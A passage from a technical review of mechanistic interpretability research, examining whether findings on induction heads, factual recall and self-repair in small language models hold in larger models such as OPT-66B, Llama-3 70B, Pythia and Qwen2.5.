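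The largest model in this debate is OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimated how important each head was for 14 tasks, such as answering science questions. They then removed heads, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

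Bansal and colleagues also looked for induction heads. A small set of heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, scored well on both attention and copying. To see whether these were the important heads, they added up the attention scores of the remaining heads at each stage of removal. Most of the total remained after they removed the least important 20% of heads, and it fell steeply only after they removed more than 40%, so the unimportant heads had little capacity for induction. The scores also tended to be higher for heads that were important when the prompt included examples than for heads that were important when it didn't.

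Yin and Steinhardt cite the studies by Bansal and colleagues and by Crosbie and Shutova as showing that few-shot accuracy falls when induction heads are removed. But in their main experiments, Bansal and colleagues removed heads by importance, not by induction score, so their evidence about induction heads is correlational. They also could not have controlled for function-vector heads, which nobody had yet described. If induction and function-vector scores are correlated in OPT-66B, as they are in smaller models, function-vector heads could account for most of the few-shot accuracy, and the important heads would still have high induction scores.

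The study establishes that induction heads exist in a model of this size, and that many of them are among the heads that matter for in-context learning. But the symbolic induction heads in Llama-3 70B show that a large model can have several kinds of head that continue a pattern, and a test based on repeated random tokens will detect only some of them.

### Heads that copy whole words

The usual induction score can miss another kind of head, which copies a whole word at once. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, point out that copying token by token is of little use for translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. They looked for word-copying heads in four mid-size models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

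The test uses words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. At the last random token, an ordinary induction head helps predict "w". A head that carries the whole word should also help predict the next token, "ax".

To measure this, Feucht and colleagues copied the head's output at that position into a run on a second prompt. In that prompt, they had replaced the first half with other tokens, so "waxwing" never appeared in full. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of "ax" after "w":

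score = p("ax", head's output copied in) − p("ax", no change)

The heads that scored highest, called concept induction heads, were mostly different from token induction heads, which copy single tokens. A token induction head attends to the next token, while a concept induction head tends to attend to the last token of the next word, where models usually store information about the whole word.

They then removed each kind of head and gave the model a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list. The second list repeated the words or gave their English translations, synonyms, or antonyms. The results below are for Llama-2 7B.

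| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |

Llama-3 8B and OLMo-2 7B gave similar results, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia 6.9B. Models without their main token heads also began to paraphrase. For example, when asked to copy a short Python loop, Llama-3 8B wrote different code for the same task.

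Concept induction heads support part of the original proposal because they do something close to fuzzy induction, finding the corresponding item earlier in the text and copying its meaning. But Olsson and colleagues had based their argument on heads that both copied random tokens and matched by meaning. Results from the mid-size models count against this part of the proposal, because the heads that matter most for meaning are largely separate from those that copy literally.

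The difference was already visible in one of the 2022 examples. The translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for attending to the expected token, so it would count as a strong induction head by that test alone. But it scored only 0.20 for copying the token. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process the head's output further.

Concept induction heads and function-vector heads could have complementary roles. To translate the next word of a list, a model has to determine which word to translate and that the task is translation. A concept induction head could supply the word and a function-vector head the task. If so, no single kind of head would fully explain in-context learning, even within a single task.

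### The motif and the explanation

The induction-head pattern has transferred well to larger models. Both two-layer models and OPT-66B contain heads that continue a repeated sequence, and removing these heads from mid-size models disrupts literal copying, as the two-head mechanism predicts.

Induction heads account for much of what small models gain from a longer text, which is a narrower claim than the original paper's title suggests. For few-shot learning, the evidence from models of up to 7 billion parameters is against heads that only copy literally, but fuzzy forms of induction remain plausible, especially where the answer is a label already in the prompt. The two main results for large models come from different experiments on different models. Function vectors are enough to trigger a task in Llama-2 70B, and induction heads are common among the important heads of OPT-66B. Todd and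 colleagues have already identified the function-vector heads in Llama-2 70B, so removing each kind of head in that model, while keeping heads that belong to both kinds, would allow a direct comparison.

This case fits the view that general patterns carry over from small models to large ones while their uses change. It also suggests that the gap between small and large models is not always what misleads researchers. Induction heads had visibly become less important by about 1 billion parameters, so comparing several small models, with few-shot accuracy as the measure, could have revealed the decline without testing a large one.

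## Whether factual recall works the same way in larger models

Induction heads reuse what is already in the prompt, but to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to use a fact stored in its weights during training. Researchers worked out how this happens mainly by studying two models, the small GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and the mid-size GPT-J (6 billion). Larger models contain many more facts and might store or retrieve them differently.

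### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022) looked for where in the network a fact first affects the answer. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise in place of a second prompt. They added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which made the answer "Seattle" less likely. They then repeated the noisy run but restored one vector from the run without noise, at one token and one layer.

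indirect effect = p("Seattle", noise, one vector restored) − p("Seattle", noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. This strong effect at such an early layer was new. Restoring vectors at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects in late layers, as expected, because the model is about to output the answer there.

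MLP layers produced most of the effect at the subject's last token. Restoring only their outputs there had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then restored clean vectors while holding the MLP layers at that token to their noisy outputs. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, so they had mattered mainly because later MLP layers processed them. Zhang and Nanda later showed in the same model that the sizes of all these effects depend on the use of noise.

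Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they edited facts with a method called ROME. An MLP layer ends by multiplying a vector k by a matrix W. They treat k as a key that identifies the subject, and W·k as a value that contains facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" and change the matrix to

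W′ = W + (v − W·k) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ · k)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps to limit the effect on other subjects. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test. Ordinary training of a single layer reached 99.6%, however, so a high success rate alone says little about where the fact was.

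### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On their account, the models complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" in three steps:

1. *Enrichment.* At "Music", the last token of the subject, early MLP layers add many facts about Beats Music to the residual stream.
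2. *Passing on the relation.* Attention brings the information that the prompt asks for an owner to the last position, "by".
3. *Extraction.* In later layers, attention heads at "by" attend to "Music" and pick out "Apple".

To examine the first step, they converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores over the vocabulary, as if it had come from the final layer. With "Iron Man" as the subject, the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

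For the other two steps, they blocked attention from the last position to chosen tokens over several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect appeared in later layers. The model therefore seems to use the relation before the subject.

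In 68% of prompts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one GPT-2 XL attention layer at the last position. The same was true of MLP layers in only 31% of prompts. When attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the subject, so the attention heads were selecting it from many candidates.

Some of the knowledge also appears to be in the attention heads. For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map the subject directly to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45. So even in the models researchers used to develop the account, MLP layers may not store every fact, and attention does not clearly extract the answer for about a third of prompts.

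### Editing a fact where it does not seem to be

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the same place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect in a layer with the success of a ROME edit there:

rewrite score = (p(new answer) after − p(new answer) before) / (1 − p(new answer) before)

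A rewrite score of 1 means the edit made the model certain of the new answer. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found an average rewrite score above 96% in every layer they tested except the last. Edits succeeded so often that the tracing effect had little variation left to explain, and much of the 94.7% of variance explained by layer choice probably reflects failures in the last layer. But if an edit works in almost any layer, its success can't show where the fact was stored beforehand. They report similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble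 causal tracing, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did.

This means that ROME's success is no longer evidence for the account, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the tracing and blocking experiments. It also matters for anyone hoping to use a small model's circuit to change a large model's behaviour, because even a correct description of how a model recalls a fact may not show the best place to intervene.

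### Several partial mechanisms

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that models recall facts through several separate mechanisms rather than a single route from subject to answer. Each mechanism pushes towards the right answer. One alone may be too weak to determine the answer, but their contributions add up in the residual stream.

Suppose one component adds 2 to the logit of every word associated with Beats Music, such as "headphones" and "Apple", and another adds 2 to the logit of every company name, such as "Sony" and "Apple". Only "Apple" gains 4, even though neither component singles it out. This resembles the heuristic neurons that researchers found for arithmetic in Llama-3 8B. If recall works this way, a researcher who ablates one mechanism may see little effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that mechanism.

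### Replications in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers at the subject's last token again had large effects. In the Qwen models, attention in the earliest layers also had large effects. Each DeepSeek model built from a Qwen or Llama model behaved much like that model.

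Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers, but their two tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding the most important MLP layer to its noisy output reduced the tracing effect by 84%, compared with only 8% for the most important attention layer. When they instead set five neighbouring attention layers to zero, the model's vector at the subject contained far fewer related words. They trust the second test more because information can bypass a single attention layer.

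That test still does not show where the facts are stored. Most names have several tokens, and only attention can carry information from "Beats" to the position of "Music". Blocking early attention would therefore disrupt recall even if MLP layers stored every fact. *Architecture, Not Scale* also reports that recall in Qwen2.5 depends on a single attention layer, which could be true whether attention or MLP layers store the facts. The difference between model families is also inconsistent, since Llama-3.2 3B depended on early attention in the same test.

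*Too Late to Recall* (2025) extends the comparison to Gemma. It reports that all the language models tested had the two sites Meng and colleagues had found, one in early layers at the subject and one in middle to late layers at the last token. These models include Gemma-3 12B and the language models inside three LLaVA systems, which answer questions about images. Attention and MLP layers were active at both sites.

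Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how early the vectors for a prompt's subject contain what the model needs to answer. They gave Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", froze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after one layer and reused them in all later layers. The earliest layer after which they could freeze the vectors and still get a correct answer was, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

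Both are earlier than the peak in GPT-2 XL, though the measures differ. In most of these prompts the relation also comes before the subject, so the model has already processed the words about a mother tongue when it reaches "Merkel" and may need to recall only one fact. The experiment therefore supports the view that recall happens at the subject, but it does not test whether the model loads many facts at once, as Geva and colleagues describe for GPT-2 XL.

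Hochman and colleagues next looked for layers that the computation could skip. They fed activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, into the skipped layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". Most facts needed several layers, but 33% of the routes in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one. When the search could also use deeper layers, it found a second route for about 80% of facts in each model. These routes ended around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen.

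This may explain the editing results. If the subject's vector has to pass through several stages, editing any of them could change the answer, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere. However, Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models normally use the second routes.

Extraction also seems more complicated than the three-step account suggests. When the later layers received only the subject's finished vector, the model failed to produce the right answer for 45% of facts in Llama and 56% in Qwen. For those facts, it also needed the subject's vectors from earlier layers. Information about the subject can evidently start moving to later tokens before the model has finished processing the subject.

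### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If MLP layers store facts, such a model might divide its facts among the experts.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion in total. They added noise to the subject, restored the combined output of one layer's experts at the last token, and measured how much this increased the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. They chose the layer using 128 facts and tested it on another 128.

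| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 8 |
| Experts used for each token | 8 | 2 |
| Layer chosen | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
| Gain from restoring the whole layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Gain from restoring the selected expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |

In Qwen, one expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect and did better than the other experts active on the same prompt. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one, but restoring both active experts worked better than restoring other pairs. So the same kind of layer can have its contribution concentrated in one expert in one model and shared between experts in another.

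These results concern only the last token, so they do not test enrichment at the subject. They also do not show that the experts retrieved the fact, because attention may have brought the answer to that position first. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) provides some evidence that attention and experts work together. In a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, suppressing one attention head reduced the router's average preference for its top four experts by 54% and lowered the right answer in the model's ranking.

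The table shows how far through each model the two main steps occurred. Each percentage is a layer number divided by the model's number of layers, and the percentages come from different measures.

| Models | Recall at the subject | Activity at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Peak effect at 31% | Heads that map subjects to answers, mostly at 50% to 94% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Ready by 14% on average | Not tested separately |
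| Qwen3 8B | Ready by 22% on average | Not tested separately |
| 17 models up to 14 billion parameters | Early layers | Not the focus |
| Gemma-3 12B | Early layers | Middle to late layers |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Not tested | Experts at 59% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not tested | Experts at 92% |

### Facts that take two steps

A model could complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by first recalling John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono. This is a harder test of the account, because the model has to recall the second fact after using some of its layers to recall the first.

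Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such prompts in six models, including Llama-3 70B. They removed prompts that a model could answer even with one of the key parts missing. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" might just associate the song with her.

To find out when a vector represented Lennon, they inserted it into a separate prompt that lists people and things with a short description of each. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the first step as complete. They looked for Lennon at "Imagine" and for Ono at the last token. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared. The wrong answers come only from prompts where the model knew both facts separately.

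| Model | Layers | First step, right answers | First step, wrong answers | Second step, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |

The steps came in the expected order in all six models, but in Llama-3 70B their average positions were less than four layers apart. The averages include only cases where the method could identify the person. When Llama-3 70B answered correctly, the method did so in 63% of cases for the first step and 86% for the second, so the narrow gap might reflect which prompts the method worked on.

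Biran and colleagues also checked which layers wrote the final answer at the last token, much as Geva and colleagues had done. On prompts that the models answered correctly, MLP layers wrote the answer more often than attention layers in all six models. In Llama-3 70B, MLP layers wrote it on 48% of prompts and attention layers on 22%. The result was the reverse in GPT-2 XL, where the prompts required only one fact.

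Biran and colleagues suggest that the models fail when they finish the first step too late, because the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. The averages only partly support this. The first step came noticeably later for wrong answers in Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and Pythia 12B, but slightly earlier in two of the other models.

Their causal test is more direct. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, so that the model processed it again. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, at least one such change produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit on how useful the method would be in practice, since it counts a success if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. But it shows that a model can often complete the second step when earlier layers process the later vector.

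The image models in *Too Late to Recall* seem to have a related problem, because they have to recognise the subject of a picture before they can recall a fact about it. The LLaVA models used the early MLP layers when the prompt named the subject, but not when it showed a picture. Gemma-3 12B used a similar pathway in both cases.

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", as they had predicted from the graph.

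Swapping Claude's representation of Texas for that of California shows that the model uses the intermediate step on this prompt. Decoding Lennon from a vector is weaker evidence, because it does not prove that the model uses him to reach the answer. The swap does not show whether attention heads extract "Austin" as Geva and colleagues describe, because attribution graphs leave attention patterns fixed. Researchers have found similar two-step graphs in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, so the swap also gives no evidence that the mechanism depends on model size.

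### What researchers have tested above 10 billion parameters

Recall at the subject in early layers is the best-supported part of the account. It recurred in models of up to 14 billion parameters from several developers, although the role of early attention in Qwen remains unclear. Several layers contribute to recalling a given fact, which contradicts the idea that a single layer stores it. At least in the two 8-billion-parameter models, most facts can also be recalled by a second route.

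The evidence on extraction by attention heads is mixed. Attention wrote the answer more often than MLP layers did in GPT-2 XL, but less often in Llama-3 70B and the other models tested on two-step prompts. Both kinds of layer were active late in Gemma-3 12B, which fits either pattern. Repeating the comparison in Llama-3 70B with prompts that need only one fact could help show whether the difference comes from the prompts or the models.

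No study seems to have removed the early MLP layers at the subject tokens in a dense model (one without experts) of that size. The experiment only requires changing the model's activations, so researchers could run it on Llama-3 70B without training an auxiliary model.

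## Whether circuits spread out and gain backups as models grow

Hochman and colleagues found that two 8-billion-parameter models could recall most facts by a second route. If larger models have more parts that do the same job, they could use the same algorithm as a small model, yet it could be impossible to isolate. Removing any one head would have little effect on the output, and a search based on ablation would return many weak candidates.

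As models grow, a job could be spread across many heads that each do a little of it whenever the model runs. Or a few heads could do most of it while others contribute only once those are removed, as the backup name-mover heads do in GPT-2 small. According to *Architecture, Not Scale*, the field's standard assumption is that larger models are more redundant and more spread out, but researchers have rarely tested this under controlled conditions.

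### How a model makes up for a lost head

Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the score of the right answer. Removing it would lower the score by 2 if nothing else changed, but the score falls by only 0.5 because later parts of the model supply the other 1.5. The table shows one way this could happen, with invented numbers.

| Contribution to the right answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
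| The removed head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A backup head | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| A component that lowers the answer's score | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Final normalisation | – | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The normalisation row comes from the model dividing the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size just before it computes the logits. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the remaining components contribute slightly more to the logits.

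Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

The head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit, is 2 in the intact model. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.5, so the repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. A researcher who ranked heads by ablation would give this head a quarter of the importance that its direct effect suggests. Both figures are correct, but the direct effect measures the head's contribution in the intact model, while ablation measures the net loss after repair.

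### Repair in Chinchilla, GPT-2, Pythia and Llama

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one whole layer with its output on other prompts and recorded how the contributions of later layers changed. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer lowered it less.

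In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The attention response mattered more after damage to earlier layers. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the repair came from MLP layers. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, caused GPT-2 to develop backups. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so the repair in this model must have some other cause.

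Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M up to Llama-7B. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed repair, in every model family and at every size they tried. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that they had trouble summarising it as one percentage. On some tokens, the right answer's score was higher after the ablation than before. They did not claim that repair grows with model size.

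Much of the repair came from normalisation and MLP neurons rather than backup heads. Normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though this figure is a rough guide because computing it required capping extreme values. The MLP neurons contributed because they normally erase what a head writes. If a head adds x and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the largest contributor among the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases. But the largest contributors changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

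Normalisation and weaker erasure threaten circuit analysis less than backup heads do. A backup head gives the model another way to carry out a step, so missing it means missing part of the circuit. Normalisation and weaker erasure only make the damage from removing a component look smaller than it is. Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit search only needs to identify which components matter, and since a few usually matter far more than the rest, partial repair will seldom hide them.

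*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair on IOI was already present before the ablation. Seven heads responded in proportion to the strength of the damage, and all seven were counterweights, meaning heads that already opposed the favoured answer in the undamaged model. This does not explain every head's response. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that after all three name-movers were removed, the known backup heads contributed about four times as much as all the remaining heads together (1.68 against 0.39). The paper retests each candidate head after removing the name-movers, which reveals heads that ablating one at a time would miss.

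Layers can also oppose one another in an undamaged model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The pattern appeared at several sizes within these families but was absent from GPT-2 and Phi. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer in Llama 3 should therefore remove some of the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. Someone comparing GPT-2 with a larger Llama model could mistake this difference between families for an effect of size.

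### Repair at six sizes of one family

The best test of whether repair grows with size keeps to one family. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied IOI in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They looked for retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its score much as name-movers do in GPT-2 small. In each model, they removed enough of these heads to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how far the logit difference fell. The two are related by

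loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − effect of normalisation

Suppression released is how much less the copy-suppression heads lower the right name's score. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. The last column gives the number of heads that account for 90% of the attention heads' positive response.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Share repaired | Responding heads |
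|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 9 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 1 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 14 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 19 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 32 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 34 |

The three smallest models slightly overcompensated for the damage, while the two largest repaired about a third of it. Net repair therefore shrank as models grew, although more heads took part.

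The models also differed in how they repaired the damage. In the 410-million-parameter model, most of the repair came from copy-suppression heads, which normally reduce the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits. In the 12-billion-parameter model, these heads reduce it by only 0.2 logits, so there was little suppression to release. In the 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models, nearly all of the repair came from other attention heads.

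Backup heads still mattered in the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their normal output to stop them reacting to the damage, the loss grew by 0.30 logits. Yet the net response of all the remaining attention heads had been only 0.07 logits. Some heads may have changed in a harmful direction and cancelled part of the help, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

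Damaging the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, produced a similar trend. In Pythia, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% at 410 million parameters to 91% at 12 billion, with some ups and downs in between. In OPT, a second model family, it rose from 41% at 125 million to 98% at 6.7 billion.

These results all come from one easy task, with one training run per model. The main experiment also set the heads' outputs to zero, which Rushing and Nanda found can disturb normalisation more than other kinds of ablation. The results do not predict repair in other model families. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, though they ablated whole layers and used factual prompts. Still, Gupta and colleagues looked for repair in the same circuit at six model sizes and found the opposite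 of what one would expect if larger models were harder to damage.

### Pythia against Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh measured how spread out a circuit is by counting how many heads he had to ablate, most important first, before a model lost 80% of its performance on a task. He tested induction on repeated random tokens. For factual recall, he used either all the facts a model knew or only those that every model in its family knew.

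| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the induction task, so its induction result means little. Within Pythia, the number of ablations rises with model size for induction but falls when each model is tested on the facts it knows. For facts that every model in the family knows, the number falls and then rises again. The choice of facts alone changes the count for Pythia-6.9B from 4 to 93. Even without the Qwen results, these numbers don't consistently support the idea that circuits spread out as models grow.

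Venkatesh attributes the gap between the families to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not. Engineers introduced it to save memory. The heads in a group share keys and values and differ only in their queries:

output of head i = softmax(query of head i · keys of its group) × values of its group

Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that a model built on Llama-3 8B has 32 heads and eight sets, so four heads share each one. A head's values are the information it can copy. According to Venkatesh, sharing values forces everything the heads copy through a few channels, and the circuit becomes concentrated there.

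The counts in the table are not directly comparable, however, because removing a shared set of values disables every head that uses it. One ablation therefore removes six or seven heads in Qwen but only one in Pythia. In each Qwen model, the five heads that Venkatesh lists as most important for IOI all share one set of values, so a single ablation removes all five. Counted in heads, breaking the IOI circuit takes six or seven removals in Qwen and two to five in Pythia, which reverses the result. For induction, the six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could have removed up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The gap is too large to explain this way only on factual recall, where the count is seven heads or fewer in Qwen and 50 to 135 in Pythia for the facts known to the whole family.

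The evidence on factual recall has a different problem. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both factual recall and IOI are in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer builds on layer 0's output, so removing a quarter or half of its attention may damage the model on any text. If so, the ablation has not located a circuit for facts. Venkatesh showed that removing heads in other layers did no such harm, but he did not report how the layer-0 ablation affects performance on ordinary text. A simple check would be to measure how much worse the ablated model predicts unrelated prose.

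*MIRAGE* (2026) gives another reason to suspect that layer 0 of Qwen is a special case. The researchers removed each head in turn and measured the effect on a quite different signal, one that a detector reads from a model's activations. All ten of the most critical heads were in layer 0 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but none were in Mistral-7B. Removing the top five together left the Qwen model with 32% of the signal's original strength and Mistral with 82%. Like Qwen, Mistral uses grouped-query attention, so that design alone does not produce a bottleneck in the first layer or a concentrated circuit.

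Another weakness of the IOI results is that the Pythia models were barely doing the task. Venkatesh recorded an average logit difference of 0.41 for Pythia-1.4B, or odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the right name. Gupta and colleagues, using their own set of sentences, recorded 4.21 for the same model, or odds of about 67 to 1. Breaking 80% of such a slight preference is weak evidence about the circuit the model uses when it is confident.

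*Architecture, Not Scale* is also inconsistent about its smallest Qwen model. The results table gives one ablation for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the text gives eight. This affects one of the paper's main claims, that Qwen's factual circuits collapse abruptly to a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the table is right, the number of ablations stayed the same and only the location changed, from layer 4 to layer 0. The paper also attributes the same 97.2% drop in accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B to removing one group of heads in layer 0 in one place, and to removing all of that layer's attention in another.

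Finally, Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that isolating the effect of attention design would require matched models trained with and without grouped queries. No such comparison seems to exist yet. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) reports a matched comparison of a different design choice, using three GPT-2 models of the same size with 6, 12 or 24 heads per layer. A score for how well heads could stand in for one another ranged from 0.20 to 0.26 and was lowest in the model that predicted text best. Design can evidently change redundancy without changing the number of parameters, though the change here was modest.

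### More heads, or a larger share of them

Larger models usually have more heads, so a circuit can gain heads without taking up a larger share of the model. Gupta and colleagues counted the retrieval heads in each Pythia model, using a lenient test that also includes heads linking the two mentions of the repeated name. The table lists their counts alongside the total number of heads.

| Pythia model | Heads in the model | Retrieval heads | Share |
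|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 128 | 27 | 21% |
| 410M | 384 | 98 | 26% |
| 1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% |
| 6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% |
| 12B | 1,440 | 389 | 27% |

The number of retrieval heads follows the total number of heads in the model, not the number of parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model has the fewest retrieval heads because its designers gave it few, large heads. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has no more heads than the 2.8-billion-parameter model, either in total or in the circuit.

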